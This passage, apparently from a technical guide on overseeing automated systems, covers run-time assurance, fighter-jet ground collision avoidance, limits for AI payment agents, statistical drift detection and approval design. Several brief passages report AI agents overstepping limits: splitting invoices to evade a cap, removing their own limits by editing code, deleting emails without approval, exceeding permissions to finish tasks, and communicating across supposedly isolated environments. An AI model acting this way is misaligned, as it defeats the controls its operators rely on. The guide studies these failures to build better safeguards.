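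*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a forecast instead of a fixed wait. Control returns to the main controller only if another switch is unlikely for a chosen number of time steps. The margin to the switching threshold must be at least its current rate of change multiplied by that period. For a period of two seconds, a drone approaching the threshold at 20 m/s would need 40 metres to spare. A hovering drone would pass this test anywhere because its margin is not changing, so the system must also stay within its operating limits for the same period whatever the controller does. The return rule does not affect safety in this design, because the monitor can always switch back to the fallback. A stricter rule would mainly keep the fallback in control for longer than necessary.

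A designer can also limit how often control returns to the complex function. The 2017 edition of F3269 suggested treating repeated recoveries in one mission as a sign that the complex function is not performing properly. It also allowed for recovery functions that keep control until the flight ends. A reasonable rule for the delivery drone would be to land after the third recovery.

### Auto GCAS

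The US Air Force has used run-time assurance in fighter aircraft since 2014. In its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the pilot is the untrusted controller. Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that the system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

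Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying another aircraft, saw the dive and radioed three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the student's aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025), such a blackout lasts 12 seconds on average, and recovery takes another 15. The instructor, a human on the loop, noticed the fault quickly and knew what to do, but could only give orders to an unconscious pilot.

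The system acts as late as it can because of how its designers ranked their requirements, which Shapiro lists in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that pulled up early would ruin low-level missions. A fighter specialist at AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, says that a successor that also avoids other aircraft leaves pilots free to train at close quarters because it too acts at the last possible instant. But a late recovery leaves no time for a second attempt, so the threshold has to be accurate.

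Pilots can override the automatic ground collision avoidance system, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. False activations remain a concern, because a sudden climb can be dangerous and pilots may stop trusting a system that takes over without cause. The US Marine Corps has a version for its older F/A-18s that intervenes only after the pilot has missed every warning. The Aviationist reports that 16 of that version's 64 test flights were used to check for false warnings and recoveries.

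The latest published count is 15 aircraft saved (12 F-16s and three F-22s), from The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots in the 12 F-16s. With one pilot in each F-22, the total is 16 pilots. The Aviationist was still using the 2022 aircraft count in November 2025, so the true number may now be higher. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an undated count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

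Deciding what counts as a save takes some judgement. In the 2016 case, the instructor could not tell at first whether the system or the student had pulled up, and only the cockpit recording showed which. The test record is good but limited. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. By the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials), the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 560, and that limit holds only if the tests resembled real emergencies.

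### Correcting an action or taking over

Auto GCAS takes control from the pilot for a few seconds. A *safety filter* leaves the main controller in charge and changes only its unsafe commands, by as little as possible. The delivery drone's fastest safe speed at 29 metres from the boundary is 12 m/s. If the network commands 20 m/s, the filter lowers this to 12 m/s and the drone continues its delivery.

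The filter interferes less but is harder to build. Jäger and colleagues point out that, for some vehicles, it has to solve a difficult optimisation problem in every control cycle and may not find an answer in time. Near the boundary it can also switch on and off rapidly, which wears out the motors. A compromise is to blend the commands of both controllers, giving the fallback more weight as the danger grows. But the commands can cancel each other out, so that if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the vehicle goes straight into it.

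Jäger and colleagues prefer switching for machines with little computing power. They let the monitor choose among several fallbacks depending on the circumstances, to avoid unnecessary interventions. The one wheeled robot they tested stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, but it was following a path, which is a fairly simple task.

The comparison is different for software agents, because many of their actions have no slightly safer version. Paying half of a wrong invoice, for example, is still wrong. A filter for a payment agent therefore mostly refuses actions, just as an infusion pump refuses a dose above its ceiling or a broker's system refuses an oversized order. Refusing a single payment lets the wage run continue, but it also leaves the agent in control, and the agent may try to get around the limit by splitting a £60,000 invoice into smaller payments. It makes sense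 to use both methods, refusing each forbidden action and switching to the fallback after, say, five refusals in ten minutes.

### Limits for software agents

All five parts have equivalents in the accounts department. The language model is the complex function. A gateway between the agent and the bank acts as monitor and switch, and the input manager is code that looks up the amount owed in the purchasing system. The recovery function is a short program that pays only the wages and the rent. The agent must not be able to change any of the trusted parts. A company whose agents also write its software needs to take particular care over this, because an agent that can edit the gateway's code can remove its own limits.

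*Least privilege* means giving each program only the access that its task requires. The payment agent has to read purchase orders and submit payments, but not add payees or raise its own limit. If PocketOS's agent had held a token that could not delete backups, the company would still have had backups to restore. Broad access is easier to grant than narrow access, and people seldom remove it once a task is finished. If permissions expire by default, someone has to act to keep access rather than to remove it.

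A *spending cap* limits the total loss, but how well it works depends on where the check takes place. Suppose a company will accept at most £50,000 in wrong payments to new bank accounts, and a faulty agent could send £20,000 a minute. A monitor that reads the bank statement once a minute and needs 30 seconds to cut off the agent can be 90 seconds late, during which the agent sends £30,000. If another £5,000 may be on its way but not yet on the statement, the monitor must act when the statement shows £15,000. If the bank instead checks the running total before it releases each payment, there is no delay to allow for, and the cap can be the full £50,000.

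An *allowed-action list* sets out the only actions the agent may take. A list of forbidden actions is weaker, because it permits any action nobody thought to forbid. Entries on an allowed-action list have to be narrow. "Send email" would allow the agent to write to anyone, while "send a payment notice to the supplier's registered address" would not. An entry that lets the agent run any program makes the rest of the list almost pointless.

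Even a good list can fail if it covers only individual actions. The calendar agent that revealed a user's medical appointment used only ordinary tools. A rule about sequences of actions could have prevented this, for example by requiring approval for any message the agent sends to other people after reading a private entry. Such a rule would also delay many harmless messages.

An *isolated environment* is a separate computer, real or virtual, with its own files and no network connections except those its operators have approved. It protects against mistakes nobody thought to list. A coding agent that works on a copy of the database, with no route to the original, cannot delete the original, whatever command it runs. Isolation suits testing and software development best. A payment agent has to connect to the bank, so that connection needs the other limits.

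### How boundaries fail

A boundary protects only in the conditions it covers. In 2001 a test pilot and a photographer died when their F-16 flew into the ground. The commander of the pilot's former squadron says in an Air Force Reserve Command article that an automatic pull-up could have saved them, but their aircraft did not have the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reported that only about two-thirds of F-16s had it.

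The US Navy took longer to adopt Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) quotes budget documents in which the Navy acknowledges that the system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that installation on the newer models would begin. A company can leave a similar gap in protection if it caps what its AI agent sends through the bank but also gives the agent a company credit card that the cap doesn't cover.

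A boundary can also fail while all its parts work as designed. If the delivery drone's network and monitor both rely on the same satellite receiver, and the receiver is off by 40 metres, the drone can cross the boundary while the monitor calculates it is safely inside. A more careful threshold calculation will prevent this common-cause failure only if the formula allows for a position error that large.

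Torens and colleagues describe a limit on aviation systems that detect and avoid other aircraft. Many aircraft broadcast their precise positions, but an attacker can forge these broadcasts. An avoidance system may therefore manoeuvre automatically only if a second sensor has confirmed the other aircraft's position. Among other conditions, the two measurements must agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile in distance and 200 feet in altitude, and the system must repeat the check every ten seconds.

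The payment agent's monitor also needs a second source. It should check each payment against the purchase order, which a different program recorded before the invoice arrived, rather than rely on the same PDF reader as the agent. The section on combining the layers shows how much this independence helps.

Isolation can fail because operators assume it without testing it. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another during a security evaluation in July. Two environments with no direct connection may still share a log, a file store or another service that carries information between them. Operators can look for such routes by placing a harmless marker in one environment and checking whether an agent in another can find it. They should repeat the test whenever the configuration changes. Until the environments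 pass, an analyst calculating exposure should treat their agents as a single system and add the agents' action rates.

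## Noticing drift before it causes harm

A limit of £5,000 per payment does not stop a thousand wrong payments of £50. Losses like these often begin when something changes after testing has ended, and they continue until someone notices. In the earlier example, detection took ten of the 16 minutes needed to stop the payment agent.

### Five things that can change

A deployed language model can drift in more ways than an older prediction model. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists drift in the prompts, the model itself, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback and the refusal policy. For a payment agent or a hospital's prediction model, five things are practical to watch. Staff can take the measurements in the last column before they know how the system's decisions turned out.

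| What changes | Example | What staff can measure the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A supplier redesigns its invoices, or a hospital replaces its laboratory equipment | Spread of amounts, share of empty fields, number of tests ordered |
| Relation between inputs and outcomes | A request to change bank details used to mean that a supplier had moved bank, and now more often means fraud | Errors in a random sample that a person checks |
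| Model | The vendor replaces the model behind the same name | Answers to a fixed set of test prompts |
| Users | Clerks approve in three seconds what used to take them forty | Time per review, share of outputs they change |
| Safety settings | A manager raises a cap for one busy week and forgets to lower it | Differences between the live settings and the approved copy |

A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is the hardest kind of drift to detect, because the inputs can look the same. For example, fraudsters try to make their requests to change bank details look genuine. Checking the daily sample only partly solves this, since the person checking may be fooled too.

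Companies that rent a language model usually cannot see when the vendor changes it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which vendors serve their models, across ten vendors. They recorded the probabilities that each model gave to possible first words or word fragments of its answer. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared each set of 24 responses with the previous 24 and flagged only very large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Nobody outside the vendors can confirm these changes. When the researchers asked four vendors about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

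Checking a model for changes using its output probabilities costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint, but only 23 per cent of the endpoints reachable through one large gateway returned those probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It looks for prompts to which the model is almost equally likely to give different answers, so that even a tiny change to the model alters how often it gives each one. This method costs a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

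Users change partly because of the system. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation on intensive care data in which prediction models, once in use, could impair their own performance and that of other models. For example, if doctors act on a warning and prevent a kidney injury, the records show a high-risk patient who stayed well. A model later trained on those records may underestimate the risk. Users who rely on a system may also lose the skill to check it, a problem covered in the section on preparing people to take over.

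Safety settings can disappear without anyone changing them. Language-model agents have a limited working memory, and when it fills up, many systems replace the conversation with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the summary, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. Across their wider tests, the summaries kept 17 per cent of such instructions on average. Storing the instructions separately and adding them back after each summary kept over 90 per cent. Companies rely on instructions in prompts even though these are not a containment boundary,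 and a program can check after every summary that they are still there.

### Comparing two periods

The *population stability index* (PSI) compares the spread of a quantity now with its spread in a reference period. Staff divide the values into bands and note the share of cases in each band now (p) and in the reference period (q). They then add up one term per band:

**PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)**

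Suppose half of the company's invoices used to be for less than £200, 40 per cent for £200 to £1,000 and 10 per cent for more. Now the shares are 40, 40 and 20 per cent. The bands contribute 0.022, 0 and 0.069, so the PSI is 0.09. By a common convention, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large shift. The PSI is therefore in the range for little change, even though the share of large invoices has doubled. A company that worries about large invoices should track their share directly.

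The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* needs no bands. It finds the largest gap between two cumulative curves, where F(x) and G(x) are the shares of values at or below x in the two samples:

**D = max |F(x) − G(x)|**

In the example, 90 per cent of invoices used to be for £1,000 or less and now 80 per cent are, so D is at least 0.10. With n invoices in each sample, chance alone produces a D above roughly 1.36 × √(2 ÷ n) about 5 per cent of the time. That limit is 0.136 for 200 invoices, 0.061 for 1,000 and 0.006 for 100,000. The test could easily miss the shift with 200 invoices. With 100,000, it would detect a difference of less than one percentage point, which may not matter.

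Both tests are designed for a single comparison. If staff repeat one after every new case, a false alarm becomes more likely with each repeat. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) reran another common test, set at the 5 per cent level, after each new observation. It raised an alarm on 75 per cent of data streams in which nothing had changed.

### Adding up small signs

The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart is built for continuous watching. It keeps a running score that starts at zero and never falls below it. Each new case x changes the score by the logarithm of a ratio:

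**new score = max(0, old score + ln(g(x) ÷ f(x)))**

Here f(x) is the probability of the result if nothing has changed, and g(x) is its probability after the change staff are looking for. The chart raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, h. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) explains that this works because the average step is negative before the change and positive after it. Noonan (2021), in *Online change-point detection for a transient change*, cites a proof that no other method with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay. The proof assumes that cases are independent and that f and g are known.

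Suppose the payment agent makes 3,000 payments a day and a clerk checks a random 200 of them against the purchase orders. Normally 2 per cent are wrong, and the company wants to know if that rises to 4 per cent. Each error adds ln(0.04 ÷ 0.02) = 0.693 to the score. Each correct payment adds ln(0.96 ÷ 0.98), which subtracts 0.0206. The score therefore falls by an average of 0.0063 per case before the change and rises by 0.0079 after it. With a threshold of 4, the standard approximations give:

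**cases to detection ≈ (h + e⁻ʰ − 1) ÷ 0.0079 ≈ 380**

**cases between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) ÷ 0.0063 ≈ 7,800**

At 200 cases a day, detection takes about two days, and a false alarm comes about every 39 days. The first formula assumes that the score is at zero when the change happens. Both formulas ignore that an error usually carries the score some way past the threshold. Noonan's formula for false alarms allows for this, and it raises the estimated interval between them to about 10,000 cases, or 50 days.

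Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower:

| Threshold | Average time to detect a rise to 4% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 days | 13 days |
| 4 | 1.9 days | 39 days |
| 5 | 2.5 days | 112 days |
| 6 | 3.2 days | 312 days |

Raising the alarm threshold by one point delays detection by about 15 hours and makes false alarms roughly three times rarer. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the general rule that, when false alarms are rare, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the interval between them. A higher threshold can therefore prevent many false alarms with relatively little added delay, but a company that runs the chart on 20 quantities at a threshold of 4 would still get a false alarm about every two days.

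The delay also depends on the size of the change. If the error rate jumped to 10 per cent, this chart would need only about 80 cases to raise an alarm. If it rose to 2.5 per cent, the score would tend to fall, because the average step is positive only above 2.9 per cent, and any alarm would be largely due to chance. Designers should therefore set g to the smallest change that would do unacceptable harm.

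The overall error rate can mask a fault in one group of cases. Suppose the error rate doubles for invoices from suppliers who use a new layout, and these make up a tenth of the total. The overall rate rises only to 2.2 per cent, too small a change for the chart to detect. A separate chart for that group, with 20 checked cases a day, would detect the fault in 19 days. Li found the same effect in a test where quality fell slightly in one topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the drop, but one that pooled all topics never did, however much checking it was allowed.

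### When outcomes arrive late

The clerk's check shows the same day whether a payment was wrong, so the chart needs two days to detect the drift. If the company instead learns of errors from suppliers' statements 30 days later, detection takes 32 days, and lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 would save 15 hours. At £500 per payment, the extra wrong payments cost £57,000 over the first two days and another £900,000 over the next 30.

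Delayed outcomes are normal in medicine. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023), which describes software for monitoring hospitals, uses survival 30 days after surgery as its example, and no chart can count a patient as having survived until those 30 days are over. The paper sets the alarm threshold so that the risk of a false alarm is 5 per cent a year at a hospital with one operation a day.

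Staff can watch for indirect signs of drift in the meantime. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI, suggests tracking the spread of predicted risks, the model's confidence and statistics on the inputs, with periodic checks against real outcomes. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) adds signs from the protections, such as how close the system is to its limits, how often it hits them and how many near misses occur.

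Staff can easily count how often the agent hits a limit. If the bank gateway normally refuses five payments a day and today it refuses 15, chance alone would produce a count that high only about once in 4,400 days, if refusals are independent. They are not independent when the agent submits one bad invoice ten times, so it is better to count invoices than attempts. Staff can also review near misses, such as a wrong payment that a clerk cancels before the bank releases it, to learn what would have happened without the clerk.

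*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) calls the override rate, the share of interactions that need human correction, "the ultimate drift indicator". A rising rate suggests that the system is getting worse, but a falling rate may mean either that the system has improved or that people have stopped checking. To find out which, a company can slip a few known errors into the payments its clerks review and count how many they catch, making sure that none of the test payments can reach the bank.

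A high task completion rate does not show that an agent is staying within its permissions. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined 600 runs in which agents overstepped what they had permission to do. Three language models acting as judges classified 85.4 per cent of the first violations as helping the agent with its task and showing no sign of being a mistake. An agent that ignores its limits may complete more tasks, so its success rate can rise as it becomes less safe. The figure is rough because the judges barely agreed on a companion question about why the agents had failed.

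### The sepsis alerts of 2020

Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, then counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, aligning the weeks by each system's first COVID-19 case.

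| Weeks from first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| +1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| +2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| +3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| +5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The number of patients fell by 35 per cent from three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, but alerts rose by 43 per cent. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled.

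One week after the first case, the share of patients with an alert had begun to rise, but the number of alerts was still in its usual range because hospitals had fewer patients. By the second week, the share was far outside the 9 to 10 per cent of the previous two months. A chart of it might have prompted an investigation before the nurses complained, although these are combined figures and Michigan's own may have moved differently. The PSI would have been little help, because it reaches only about 0.1 in the third week when calculated on patients with and without an alert.

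Wong and colleagues did not test whether the model had become less accurate, and it may not have. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of them may have warranted an alert. But Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short, and that hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. The pause was defensible whether or not the model's accuracy had fallen, but nurses lost whatever correct warnings it was giving.

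*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The model's area under the curve (AUC), a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. There were large differences between institutions and many false alerts. A hospital should therefore take its normal alert rate from its own records, because a figure from elsewhere could make ordinary operation look like drift.

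### Drift that does no harm

The main objection to this monitoring is that many statistical shifts are harmless. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* notes that a large change in the inputs can be benign, depending on where it falls relative to the model's decision boundary. For example, if most patients become sicker but were already far above the treatment threshold, the model's decisions stay the same.

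In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020 to simulate the use of a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. Their detector didn't need to know which patients had died. It compared the model's outputs for recent patients with those for earlier ones, using a test of the whole distribution. On artificial shifts, this combination outperformed the alternatives, which included the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

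When two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, used to diagnose heart attacks, the detector found no shift, although new equipment was an obvious concern. When another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, the detector did find shifts, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The detector found no shift over the COVID-19 pandemic period as a whole, but it found one in April 2020 when the data were checked in 14-day windows.

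Subasri and colleagues also retrained the model whenever the detector raised an alarm. During the pandemic, the retrained model outperformed the unchanged one by a reported 0.44 in AUC. A gain that large is hard to accept because the unchanged model's AUC would have to be 0.56 at most, barely better than guessing. That retraining helped is more credible than the reported size of the gain. A hospital cannot simply retrain a model at every alarm, however, because the new version may need approval, as the section on medicine explains. According to the pathology review, staff can also make a model worse if they mistake one type of shift for another and recalibrate accordingly.

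Drift can cause harm even when it is gradual. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 intensive care patients, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from the training period. A monitor that compares each month with the month before might never detect such a decline, so it should compare each month with a fixed reference period instead.

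A statistical alarm alone does not justify stopping a useful system, but the company should still investigate it. When a vendor replaces a model, the company should repeat its tests, even though the new model may be better, because it tested only the old one. It should also record how many investigations find a real problem, and drop or retune any monitor whose alarms almost never lead to one.

### Monitoring language-model agents

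Some companies use a second language model, called a *judge*, to score an agent's work. The judge can drift too. If scores fall after the vendor updates the judge, staff may wrongly blame the agent or dismiss a real fault in it as a change in the judge.

Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of examples that people have already scored and have the current judge rescore one of them at regular intervals. The agent's work cannot affect these examples, so if the judge's scores for them move away from the human ones, the judge has changed. When Li replaced a judge with a different version from the same product line, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs on one set of texts and in all 240 on another. The whole arrangement cost about 64 per cent as much as having the expensive judge score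 everything.

Evidence on how quickly agents themselves drift is much weaker. Rath's figure of a 42 per cent fall in task success comes from 847 simulated workflows, so it reflects the simulation's assumptions and is a poor guide to real agents. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.92 for a detector of unwanted changes in agent behaviour, but its developers wrote the 100 test prompts by hand and acknowledge that real ones may differ. Companies would do better to measure their own agent's normal behaviour than to borrow a threshold from either study.

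Hospitals have not gone much further in practice. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* covers many proposed methods for monitoring clinical AI, including CUSUM charts, but only a few reports of monitoring in operation.

### From alarm to action

An alarm is useful only if someone has decided beforehand what will follow. Dai and colleagues propose a ladder of responses. Crossing a hard threshold restricts what the system may do, repeated crossings switch it to a more conservative policy, and a lasting high-risk state requires a person to approve each commitment. They advise setting the thresholds with staff workload in mind, along with missed detections, false alarms and delay. For the payment agent, the ladder might look like this:

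| Response | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | The CUSUM passes its threshold, or refusals triple in a day | An analyst checks recent payments the same day while the agent continues |
| Narrow the operating domain | The errors come from one invoice layout, or the vendor has changed the model | The agent handles only the types of invoice that staff have retested, and clerks take the rest |
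| Slow | Errors are spread across suppliers and the cause is still unknown after half a day | The agent pays only invoices due that day |
| Stop | Estimated losses approach £50,000, or a safety setting is missing | The agent stops, and the fallback program pays the wages and the rent |

Slowing the agent has to mean postponing payments. Cutting its rate from 40 payments a minute to 6.25 gives people time to catch a sudden fault, but it does little against a doubled error rate, because all 3,000 payments still go out by the evening. Unlike the other triggers, a missing safety setting requires no statistics, since one occurrence is enough.

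The company can check whether its ladder is fast enough by comparing the expected loss with the £50,000 it can tolerate. With 200 checks a day and a threshold of 4, the extra errors cost £57,000 before the alarm, which already exceeds that limit. If the investigation takes half a day, another 1,500 payments go out, with 30 extra errors worth £15,000. With 600 checks a day and a threshold of 5, the loss before the alarm falls to about £25,000 and the total to about £40,000, while false alarms still come only every 37 days. Detection will sometimes take longer than these averages, so the bank's cap remains necessary.

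Milder responses to drift can be automatic, provided that they only add restrictions. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes an automatic controller that may only tighten the agent's limits or, as a last resort, stop it. If the controller could also loosen limits, an attacker could feed the monitor reassuring data to get them loosened. The design is untested, and because the controller can't undo its restrictions, false alarms will gradually leave a healthy agent too restricted to do its work. Someone must therefore be assigned to review each restriction and lift it when the evidence allows.

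Alarms need a named owner, just as stop commands do. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study on hospital AI, is named for the lack of such an owner.

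## Adding delays and approvals on purpose

The drift monitor for the payment agent needed about two days to detect a doubled error rate, and by then the wrong payments from that period had gone out. Deliberate delays and approvals give people a chance to catch some wrong payments before they are sent, without waiting for an alarm. They also hold up correct payments and take staff time, so designers have to choose where to use them.

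### Six forms of friction

| Form | Example for the payment agent | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | About five payments a minute | Small actions that add up to harm | Slows correct work too |
| Holding period | Payments to new bank accounts wait 24 hours | Actions that people can cancel before they take effect | Achieves nothing if nobody looks during the wait |
| Approval | A clerk confirms each new payee | Steps that nobody can undo | Wears out when requests are frequent |
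| Two-person approval | Two managers confirm any payment above £50,000 | Rare actions with very large losses | Doubles the work |
| Judging first | The clerk enters the amount due before seeing the agent's figure | Decisions a person can make from the original evidence | Takes longer than clicking "approve" |
| Staged release | Clerks approve every payment for the first weeks | New or changed systems | Errors that reviewers miss look like a good record |

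A rate limit has to leave room for busy moments. In a common design, the *token bucket*, each action uses up a token and new tokens arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full. The most the agent can do in a given time is:

**bucket size + refill rate × time**

The company that needed 16 minutes to stop its agent could tolerate at most 100 wrong payments. A bucket of 20 tokens, refilled at five a minute, just meets that limit, because 20 + 5 × 16 = 100. The agent can pay 20 urgent invoices at once, but a day's 3,000 invoices now take almost ten hours. All copies of the agent should share one bucket, since three copies with separate buckets could send 300 wrong payments.

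A holding period must be longer than the intervention time, so a one-hour hold is enough for a sudden fault that people can stop in 16 minutes. It does not help with a fault that takes two days to detect, unless someone checks the payments during the hold.

Approval is best kept for steps that are risky or hard to undo. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents run scientific computing jobs. By default, an agent may read logs and edit files in the user's project, but it needs confirmation to submit a job or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a write could change the agent's own permissions.

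Users can also approve a whole plan instead of each step, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists as a way to interrupt people less. A check outside the agent should then block any step not in the plan. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had seen agents do more than they were asked while staying within their permissions.

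The value of a second approver depends on how much the first one misses. In *Artificial Intelligence Evaluation of 122 969 Mammography Examinations*, a study of breast screening in Norway, two radiologists read each scan independently. For 23 per cent of the cancers found at screening, only one radiologist had flagged the scan. One reader alone would therefore have flagged about 89 per cent of those cancers on average. A second manager who can see that a colleague has already approved a payment may add less than the second radiologist did.

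If the PDF reader misreads an invoice, the approval screen shows the wrong amount. When the clerk enters the amount from the original invoice before seeing the screen's figure, a program can compare the two and flag the error immediately.

German breast screening has used a version of this on a large scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software that shows an alert only after a radiologist has called a scan normal that the AI rates as highly suspicious. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the software showed 2,233 alerts, about one for every 117 women. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. These were 12 per cent of the cancers in the group, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. Radiologists could see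 part of the AI's opinion beforehand, because the software tagged clearly normal scans in advance.

Under staged release, people review all of a system's work at first and less as evidence of its reliability builds up. A rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the error rate at three divided by the number of error-free trials, so it takes 3,000 payments without an error to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. This assumes that clerks notice every error. If they notice only 40 per cent, it takes 7,500 payments with no error noticed, or about 42 working days for a clerk who checks 180 a day. The count should start again when the vendor replaces the model.

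### What one reviewer can check

Suppose an agent takes 1,200 actions a day and each takes two minutes to check. One person can check 180 in six working hours, so reviewing every action needs about seven people. If 12 of the actions are harmful and tired reviewers catch 40 per cent of them, they find about five.

Now suppose that a risk score ranks the actions, and the riskiest tenth, 120 actions, contains 75 per cent of the harmful ones. One person can check those 120 in four hours. If that person catches 80 per cent of the harmful actions among them, they find 7.2, which is more than a team of seven found by checking every action.

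These inputs are illustrative. Reviewing only the riskiest part finds more harmful actions when:

**share of harmful actions in that part × catch rate there > catch rate under full review**

Focused review catches 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 of the harmful actions, compared with 0.4 for full review. The result would reverse if full review caught more than 60 per cent, if the riskiest tenth held less than half of the harmful actions, or if the focused reviewer caught less than about 53 per cent of those in that tenth. Full review could also be better if the three harmful actions outside the riskiest tenth did the most damage.

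A good risk score can plausibly reach 75 per cent. In the Norwegian study, the 10 per cent of scans with the highest AI scores contained 77.9 per cent of all cancers, including those diagnosed between screenings. A score for payments may do worse, because fraudsters try to make their requests look ordinary.

Some evidence also suggests that people catch a larger share of harmful cases when those cases are common. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared the routine screening results of 758 scans with a new reading of the same scans, half of which showed cancer. Radiologists caught 61 per cent of the cancers in routine screening and 81 per cent in the new reading, but the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell from 98 to 67 per cent. At that false alarm rate, the reviewer of the riskiest tenth would wrongly refuse about 37 of its 111 harmless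 actions every day. The real number should be lower, because only 7.5 per cent of the actions in that group are harmful, whereas half of the scans in the study showed cancer.

The reviewer has time for 60 more checks and should spend them on a random sample of the other 1,080 actions. The reviewer would find a harmful action in this sample only about once every seven or eight days. If harmful actions start to turn up more often, the risk score is probably getting worse at identifying them, which the reviewer could not learn from checking the riskiest tenth alone.

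### How approval wears out

Many hospital prescribing systems warn doctors who order two drugs that interact, and doctors can override the warning by dismissing it and prescribing anyway. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and put the average override rate at 79.8 per cent, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent.

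Some of these overrides are correct, for example when the patient already tolerates both drugs. Estimates of the share of overrides that are inappropriate range from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent. Only five of the 44 studies looked at clinical outcomes, so the override rate is much better established than the harm overrides cause.

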